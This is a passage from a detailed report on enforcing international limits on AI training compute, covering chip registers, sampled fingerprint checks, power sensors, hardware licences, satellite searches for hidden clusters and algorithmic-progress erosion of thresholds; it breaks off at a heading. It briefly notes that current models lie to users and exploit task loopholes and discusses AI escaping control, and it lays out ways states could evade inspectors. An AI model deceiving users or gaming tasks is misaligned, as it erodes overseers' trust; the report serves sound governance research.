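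| Limit on one training run | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the site's year | Share inspectors must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 79% | At least 21% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 7.9% | At least 92% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.8% | More than 99% |

Verifying chip use is harder across a whole country, because a developer could combine unverified chip hours from several sites. With a million H100s, inspectors would have to verify how more than 99 percent of chip time was used, even under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. They cannot rerun that much computation, so they have to rely on samples.

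### Checking a random sample

Shavit's 2023 proposal would have each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, the same kind of short code that Cankaya wants for TSMC's records. The developer would keep the training data, the code and copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, collect their fingerprints and ask the developer which training job produced them. They could re-run a short stretch of that job, from one saved copy of the model to the next, and see whether they got the same result.

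Suppose a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a country's declared chips. By the formula that Baker gives for random checks, the number needed for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of those chips is

log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.01) ≈ 230

If the forbidden run uses 1 percent of the chips, the number of checks needed is the same for a stock of 100,000 chips as for one of 10 million. But a run of fixed size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so it requires more checks. A run that used 0.1 percent of the chips would require about 2,300.

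Picking one of the chips does not automatically expose the run. Several other things have to be true:

- Inspectors can choose from all the declared chips, and the owner cannot swap a chip once it knows the choice.
- The chip saved a fingerprint during the forbidden run and still has it.
- The owner cannot delete or forge fingerprints, even with full control of the building.
- The owner has to match every fingerprint to a declared job, and cannot invent a harmless job that would produce the same one.
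- Inspectors can trace the model back to its start, so that a developer cannot present one long run as several short ones.

If only half the chips in the run would expose it when checked, inspectors need 460 checks instead of 230. If only a tenth would, they need about 2,300.

Stored fingerprints matter most when the limit is low. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about three days. With stored fingerprints, inspectors could make 230 checks at the end of the month. If they could see only what a chip was running at that moment, they would need about 2,300 checks spread over the month to have the same chance of catching the run.

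Re-running is also difficult in practice. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so inspectors have to allow for small errors without leaving room for cheating. They also need somewhere to do the work, since developers will not put their code and data on a rival's computers and inspectors cannot rely on results from the developer's own. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Confidential computing could eventually let both sides run code that each had approved without exposing the data, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government.

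### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors can also monitor chips from outside by measuring their power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so both measurements tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. When chips serve customers, the measurements vary with demand instead. Sensors on the cables could record these patterns without reading any of the data.

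Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify a training run by power use alone, because a government could disguise the pattern. The method would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record the power pattern of each kind of job at that site. Developers also use a lot of inference during post-training, when a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, which makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers.

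A great advantage of these sensors is that inspectors do not have to trust the chip. The sensors could in principle monitor older chips without security features, and Huawei chips that no American has examined. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether outside measurements could cover every such case.

### Slower links between chips

Inspectors would have less to monitor if the equipment made forbidden runs impractical. One option is to limit how much data can move between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from customers but not the far larger updates that groups exchange when they train a model together.

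An example with assumed numbers shows why this could work. If a model has 70 billion weights and each group must send two bytes per weight after every training step, one update is 140 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second link would take about 19 minutes to send it, so 100,000 steps would take three and a half years. If the same group instead generated 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for customers, at four bytes each, it would use only 0.3 percent of the link.

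Better methods weaken the limit on link speed. The hundredfold saving in the DeepMind research that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite would cut three and a half years to 13 days. Inspectors could respond by slowing the link to 10 megabits per second, which would still be enough for the text but hardly enough for video. Neither link speed would stop a single group of chips from training a model by itself. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴. Slow links are therefore a good way to enforce the higher limits in the draft treaties, but not MIRI's lower one.

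### Licences and guarantees built into hardware

A chip could also be designed to work only with a licence. The licence would cover a certain period or amount of computation, after which the chip would need a new code signed by the licensing authority. The operator could enter the code by hand, so the chip would not have to be online. A smuggled chip would work until its licence ran out.

Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act would locate a diverted chip but not disable it. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify its licence before connecting.

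The hard question for an agreement between rivals is who signs the licences. If the US government alone signed them, it could shut down China's imported chips whenever it liked. If each government signed for its own chips, the licences would not stop a government from cheating. If both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by not signing.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which James Petrie and colleagues described in 2025, would use a secure processor beside each AI chip to monitor the data going in and out and enforce agreed rules. The processor could, for example, limit which other chips the AI chip connects to or save copies of its memory for inspectors. An enclosure around both would disable the chip if someone tried to open it. The rules would be in software, so governments could change a compute threshold without replacing the hardware. Scher and Thiergart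 estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Few of these methods were ready for a treaty in December 2026.

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Usable now |
| Signed proof of a chip's identity | Built into recent Nvidia chips |
| Timed replies | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Nvidia's location software | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
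| Power and network measurements | Sensors exist, but nobody has shown that they can reliably identify a hidden run |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Proposal, needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Proposal, probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
| Renewable licences for AI chips | Proposal |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal with early designs |

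### Could rivals trust controls inside a chip?

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hidden access and kill switches would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government, which promoted it in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone ever used it. The centre also considers location methods unreliable and untested on a large scale.

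Supporters reply that a location check gives nobody control of the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, overstates the bill's protections in *The Chip Security Act* when it says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Huizenga's version says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require one, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware but thinks they would still deter large smuggling operations.

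The security objection is weak against timed replies, which use a feature that chips already have and reveal only a rough location, but it is much stronger against licences. Anyone who stole the signing key could authorise smuggled chips, and a fault in the licensing system could stop thousands of legitimate chips at once, which hospitals and banks increasingly depend on. Longer-lasting licences would reduce the danger from such a fault but give a cheating government more time before its licences expired.

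Checks on what the chips are doing also threaten privacy. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI objects that one version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods". It fears that foreign customers would turn away from American chips if companies had to report their computations to Washington. Huizenga's June version omits the phrase. Fingerprints and sealed sensors would reveal less than full logs, but re-running a computation requires someone to handle the developer's code and data.

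In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain proposals to put tracking in exported chips. China has good reason to distrust American controls, because the United States designs the chips, writes the export rules and would benefit from a secret way to disable the chips. The United States would be just as suspicious of a control that Huawei had designed.

Joint design would partly address this concern, as would the examinations by experts from both countries that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The agreement could also require both governments to approve any change to the security processor's rules. But each government would still worry that the other had found a flaw and kept it secret. An early agreement would therefore do better to rely on visits, cameras and external sensors, which both sides can inspect, and to add controls inside chips as those controls are shown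 to be reliable.

If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the owner can switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the last resort for declared chips. They consider it fairly reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point, and inspectors can keep checking that it stays off. But switching off a cluster of 10,000 H100s would idle about $300 million of equipment at 2025 prices, so governments would not want to keep the chips off for long.

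## Finding undeclared chips

A factory register starts on the day the inspectors arrive, so it leaves out every chip sold before then. If TSMC still has the identifiers of the dies it made in earlier years, inspectors could compare them with the numbers on declared chips:

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips with proof of destruction

A list of missing chips would not show where they are. It would include some chips that no longer exist, because a company that threw out a broken server in 2025 had no reason to keep proof of doing so. It would also omit the processors SMIC has made for Huawei.

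### Counting the chips already sold

The best public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used this count to work out how much computing power a government might be able to hide.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| All AI chips | 20.2 |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
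| Other or unknown owners | 3.36 |

The units called chips are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts 1 million H100-equivalents at about 5 percent of the total, which implies a total of around 20 million.

Most of the stock is easy to trace to its owners because so few companies hold it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million.

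Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could identify the owners of much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is uncertain because the count has large errors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers and does not subtract retired chips, and the top of most of its 90 percent ranges is about twice the bottom. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. That mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the "other" group, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider missing.

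Epoch AI has since located many more data centres. By 6 November 2026 its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent, according to its *Methodology*. The world's stock has also grown, probably to well over 30 million H100-equivalents, since Nvidia alone was due to make 23 million in 2026. At 45 percent coverage, more than 15 million of the total are outside the database, though most of those are probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI has not studied.

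This rapid growth gives governments a reason to start a register before they have a treaty. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold before today would make up 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16 percent, of all the computing power sold by the end of 2028. If governments began recording every sale now, inspectors starting work at the end of 2028 would have to search for a much smaller share of the stock.

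### Why the search is likely to fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of declared chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute threshold falls.

At almost any threshold, governments can still cut the power to declared chips or halt the production of new ones as a last resort. Inspectors track each of these chips individually, so their methods still work at a lower threshold, though they have more chips to check.

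A site can't be switched off until someone finds it. A lower threshold makes the search harder because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

If an agreement keeps track of all new chips, inspectors need to find only the ones hidden at the start, and that stock can only shrink. Otherwise, they have to keep searching for as long as new chips are being diverted.

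### What size of facility is detectable

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. In a satellite image, this is the main thing that distinguishes it from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment at three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Mainly on much larger buildings |
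| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of this size, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

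The evidence for putting the boundary at 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Even a program that finds half of all small sites would miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

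Some larger sites may be harder to recognise than the test suggests. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

The boundary is also set by power rather than compute, so the amount of compute that fits under it depends on the chips' efficiency. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Ten megawatts could run about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. A hidden site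 with Huawei's chips would be easier to find than one with the same compute from Nvidia's latest chips, because it would draw more power.

All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If a state were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They base this on judgement rather than tests, and say concealment needs more research. Iraq's enrichment programme went undiscovered until 1991, which is a good reason to take the possibility of a hidden site seriously.

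### Comparing the methods of detection

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Needs the inspected state's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, construction, approximate power | Small sites look ordinary | No |
| Electricity records | A large load that is steady day and night | Some factories have the same pattern | Yes |
| Sales records | How many chips a company bought | The chips may have moved | Partly |
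| Whistleblowers and interviews | What a building is for | Small sites have few staff | For interviews |
| Intelligence | Secret purchases, sites and plans | Outsiders cannot judge its reliability | No |

**Satellite images** are very good for measuring a known site. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the fans. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. In an image of Horinger from August 2026, coloured blurs on the cooling fans helped Epoch AI conclude that one building was running.

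But Epoch AI usually learns where to look from company announcements, news reports or earlier research. A New York Times article, for example, led it to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. A government would not publish such information about a secret site. Epoch AI's record is therefore better evidence that satellites can confirm a suspected site than that they can find a hidden one without other leads.

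Electricity records could help to narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays fairly flat. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have fairly flat demand, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. A steady load of 10 megawatts would be suspicious in a small building with no obvious industrial use, but not on its own. Inspectors would need electricity companies' data, which a hostile government could withhold or falsify.

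Sales records are the most useful source for working out how many chips are missing. They become less reliable after the first sale, and Epoch AI notes that much of what outsiders know about diverted chips comes from indictments and journalism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that documents from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could help reveal hidden sites. It also proposes that inspectors compare declared data centres with their building plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

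**Whistleblowers** can reveal what a building is for even if it looks ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and it was a former employee of a trading company who exposed the Toshiba Machine sale in the 1980s. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know the secret:

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^number of people

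If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. The 1 percent figure is hypothetical, and fear of punishment could make the true figure far lower.

Intelligence agencies would probably have to supply many of the leads, as they did for the IAEA. But most of a training run's distinctive network traffic stays inside the data centre, where outsiders cannot intercept it. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so agencies could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

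No single method is good enough, but several weak ones can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one would find it is 87.5 percent. Any lead would still require an inspection to confirm it or rule it out, and either government could block that inspection under the US-China version of the MIRI draft.

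### What a hidden cluster could train

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s, near the lower end of what Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. At 40 percent of their peak speed, in a year they could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is more than six times the computation used to train GPT-4. The following table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limits in the draft treaties.

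| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These times would be about half as long with 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use.

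To break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a government would have to hide about 80,000 H100s, close to the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible. Detection from outside could therefore do a lot to enforce the highest limits, but little to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 H100s could break within a year. For that limit, inspectors would have to rely on sales records and people willing to talk. A missed violation would also matter less, since a model trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP would have used less computation than DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

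A hidden cluster is also more dangerous when other developers are restricted. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and 10,000 is only 0.6 percent of that. A government with so few chips could not keep up with the leading companies without limits on training. But if a treaty limited those companies to 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret run of 10²⁶ would use a hundred times as much compute as the largest new training run allowed.

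### How hidden chips lose importance

Old chips fail, and with good factory controls, a government could not secretly replace them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year, which corresponds to an average life of five years, the cluster would shrink as follows:

| Years after the agreement | Working H100s | Computation possible in a year at that size |
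|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3 | 5,100 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5 | 3,300 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Over its life, the cluster would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would wear out before it reached a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, it could just reach that limit. But even after five years, it could spend a year training a model with twice the computation used to train GPT-4. If better training methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the cluster could also train a more capable model each year even as it lost chips.

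Hidden chips would lose importance much faster if production continued freely, because they would make up a shrinking share of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and each further tripling would cut the hidden share by two-thirds even if no chips failed. A treaty that held the stock constant would remove this effect, so tighter limits on new chips would make the old hidden ones matter for longer.

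## Whether limiting chips makes AI safer

Counting, locating and searching for chips is worth the trouble only if limits on chips make AI safer. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. AI systems need a great deal of compute to acquire dangerous abilities.
2. Better methods will not soon remove that need.
3. Limits on compute hold back dangerous work more than useful work.
4. Developers and governments use the time gained to make AI safer.

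A limit could fail on any one of these even if every government complied with it.

### Which dangers need a lot of compute

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. Companies would be unlikely to pay for this if they knew a cheaper way to get the same results.

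However, the compute used to train an AI model is a better guide to its abilities than to its dangers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. Some harms need very little compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the compute for one academic biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, such as fake images or cloned speech.

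Chip limits will therefore do little against fraud and propaganda. The premise is more plausible for the dangers that the draft treaties are meant to prevent, such as AI that can automate AI research or escape human control, because the most capable models have so far come from the largest training runs. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that an approach to AI other than today's large trained networks might need far less compute, in which case the agreement's limits would fail.

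### How a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would wear away

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given ability with less compute each year. A fixed limit on training therefore permits more capable models over time:

equivalent compute at the start = limit × (yearly improvement)^years

The table applies this to the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years of improvement at three published rates. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the most the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, would then need to train a model that matches one that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. They would need five years at the start.

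| Yearly improvement | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Multiple of GPT-4's training compute | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 | 67 days |
| 6x | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 | 8 days |
| 16x | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 205 | 11 hours |

If training became 3, 6 or 16 times more efficient each year, the treaty's members would have to divide the limit by 27, 216 or 4,096 after three years to keep the original protection. At the sixfold rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under the draft, would by then produce a model that had once taken 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than twice the threshold of the original ban.

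The 3x rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who examined the first stage of training in models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including a guess of about 4x from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 6x rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability and compares their training compute. Estimates from this method range from 1x to 50x, depending on the family of models.

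MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, it draws a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold in a weighted average. MIRI expects about a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

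These estimates are all shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x, and explains why nobody can be much more precise. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and some train models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them. Some of the gain also comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Under a treaty, developers could still distill existing large models, but nobody could train larger ones to distill from, so this source of progress would eventually run out.

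Limits might also slow algorithmic progress more directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The switch from an older design to the Transformer, which today's language models use, accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale). If so, much of the measured progress came from making training runs bigger, which a treaty would forbid. Epoch AI calculates a resulting rate of 2.23x a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years be worth as much as about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, roughly half of GPT-4's training compute. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2.23x rate depends on extrapolating their results to runs 100,000 times larger.

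Even the slower rates would make a fixed limit much weaker within a few years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators give new models a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. However, a lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller hidden clusters, which is the task they are most likely to fail at.

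### Inventing better methods on few chips

If researchers needed many chips to invent better methods, a limit on chips would also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the experiments took in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or with no more than eight H100s. The MIRI draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without declaring them.

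Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His estimates of the compute researchers used are too low because they leave out failed experiments. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully, and they might concentrate on methods that need little compute, which would make the limit easier to evade. The best evidence that limits would slow progress is that the compute used in the experiments he counted has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median experiment in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

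Progress can also come in jumps that give governments little warning, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3x a year.

AI systems that do AI research could speed this up. According to Epoch AI, the outcome depends on how much more efficient AI becomes when the total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster without more chips. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. Epoch AI's author thinks runaway improvement is less likely than he once did, because the largest gains seem to require larger training runs, but he says better training data might avoid this bottleneck.

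If he is right, limits on chips would help slow AI-led research. But *The Closing Window* notes that a model able to do AI research could make rapid progress just by running, and that restrictions on human researchers would do little to stop it. An agreement would therefore work much better if it began before such a model existed.

### Compute used after training

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it use more compute for each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives two examples, writing out long reasoning and generating many answers and keeping the best. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. A model trained with just under the 10²⁴ limit might therefore match one trained with 10²⁵ on such tests.

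Adapting a finished model to a new task also takes little compute, typically less than 1 percent of what its original training used. For DeepSeek-V3, 1 percent would be 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of what the MIRI draft allows for further training.

Inspectors could look for unusually heavy use of chips instead, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that better methods would make that sign less reliable too, since a capable model would need less compute to run. *The Closing Window* partly answers this by arguing that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a very large amount of compute, only large clusters could run it at that scale, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

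Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, doesn't reduce the total compute a developer needs, so it threatens the enforcement of a limit more than the case for having one. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

### Slowing AI or changing which AI gets built

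A limit on chips could slow all AI development equally, or it could hold back only dangerous systems. The second is better but harder to achieve, because dangerous and useful work often take similar amounts of compute. *Small models, big threats* finds that a limit low enough to stop misuse of small models would also disrupt spam filters, protein-structure prediction and the vision systems of self-driving cars.

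Rules for larger models can be more selective about which systems they restrict. Governments could set a flat cap on the size of training runs, or require a licence that developers get only if outside assessors accept their evidence of safety. They could also promote hardware that is good at running finished models but poor at training new ones, for example by slowing the links between chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues add "model locking", which would restrict the models a chip can run. The table compares the likely effects on a medical model, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and a system that does AI research without supervision. Nobody has tried any of these rules on a large scale, so the entries are inferences from how each rule would work.

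| | Flat cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Licence based on safety evidence | Hardware for running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | Legal if small and specialised, illegal if large | Legal after a costly assessment | Hospitals can use existing models, but training a large new one is difficult |
| Open-weight model | No large new ones, but existing ones stay in use | Hard to approve, because the developer cannot recall it | Easy to run, hard to retrain on a large scale |
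| Autonomous research system | Illegal only if it needs a large new training run | Illegal until the developer shows it can control the system | Can run, but cannot easily train a large successor |

A flat cap on training compute favours small, specialised models over large, general ones. This is useful if general ability is what makes AI dangerous, but the cap is a crude tool. It would ban a large medical model, however safe, unless the treaty made an exception, which the MIRI draft allows. A developer could also build a research system from an existing model and run it for longer on each problem, without any training run above the cap.

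A **licence** is the only one of these rules that depends on what the model does. Assessors could approve the large medical model and refuse the research system. They would probably be strictest with open-weight models, because they would have to consider everything that strangers might do with the weights after changing them. But how well licensing works depends on the assessors' judgement.

Allowing only hardware for running models would preserve most of the economic value of AI, since most AI compute already goes to running models. It offers the least protection against an autonomous research system, because such a system can do much of its work on that hardware. It could still invent better methods and test them in small experiments.

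Governments don't have to choose immediately among rules that would slow, steer or stop AI development. *The Closing Window* argues that all three would need largely the same infrastructure, because governments would have to know where the chips are and what they are used for.

### Whether more time would make AI safer

The main hope is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, will catch up with AI's abilities. Scher and colleagues argue that it is far behind. Developers cannot read a model's goals from its weights or set them directly, and they have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Researchers could work on these problems with existing models while a treaty held back larger ones.

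Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has modelled how much such a delay could help. Two countries are developing AI that will surpass human scientists in every field, and one is six months ahead. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which reduces the danger of all later models:

danger with safety research = danger without it × e^(−knowledge)

A year of research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause for a year and continue their safety research, the chance falls to 27 percent.

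Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of safety research to fit that scenario. The results are therefore not forecasts, and they cannot show that a pause would work. The model is more useful for showing what the benefit of a pause depends on. In the model, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because that country then protects everyone. If the slower country carries on with its own riskier development, the chance is 79 percent, almost the same as in a race.

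Gan also assumes that researchers learn as much about safety in a month with weak models as with strong ones. Some AI companies expect to learn more from strong models and hope that more capable AI will do much of the alignment research itself. If they are right, limiting chips would delay the AI most able to help. Scher and colleagues reply that early AI researchers may not be able to solve alignment, and that a system capable of solving it might not be trustworthy. This disagreement is unresolved, and it matters most for how long a pause should last, because researchers will gain little from more time once they run out of things to learn from existing models.

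### Unused chips and a sudden jump

If factories keep making chips during a pause in training, developers will have far more computing power when the pause ends. Gan's assumptions illustrate how large the effect could be. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only every twelve. Without a pause, the leading country takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. If it pauses at the beginning of that period, the time it needs afterwards is

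months needed = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(months of pause ÷ 12))

| Length of pause | Compute when the pause ends | Time needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4x | 11 months |
| 2 years | 16x | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64x | 3.6 months |

After three years of waiting, governments would have less than four months to notice and correct problems that would otherwise have appeared over a year and a half. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that both the AI Futures Project and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have warned of this danger. It also says that each intermediate model would be in use for less time, which would reduce the danger and could outweigh what waiting adds.

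The best reply is that an agreement can limit chip production as well as training. If the stock of chips stayed constant during the pause, the leading country would again need 18 months. The members could also lift the training limit in stages. This answer works well against accumulated chips but less well against accumulated ideas, because researchers could keep improving their methods on small clusters and apply them all at once when the limits ended.

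### Power in the hands of licence holders

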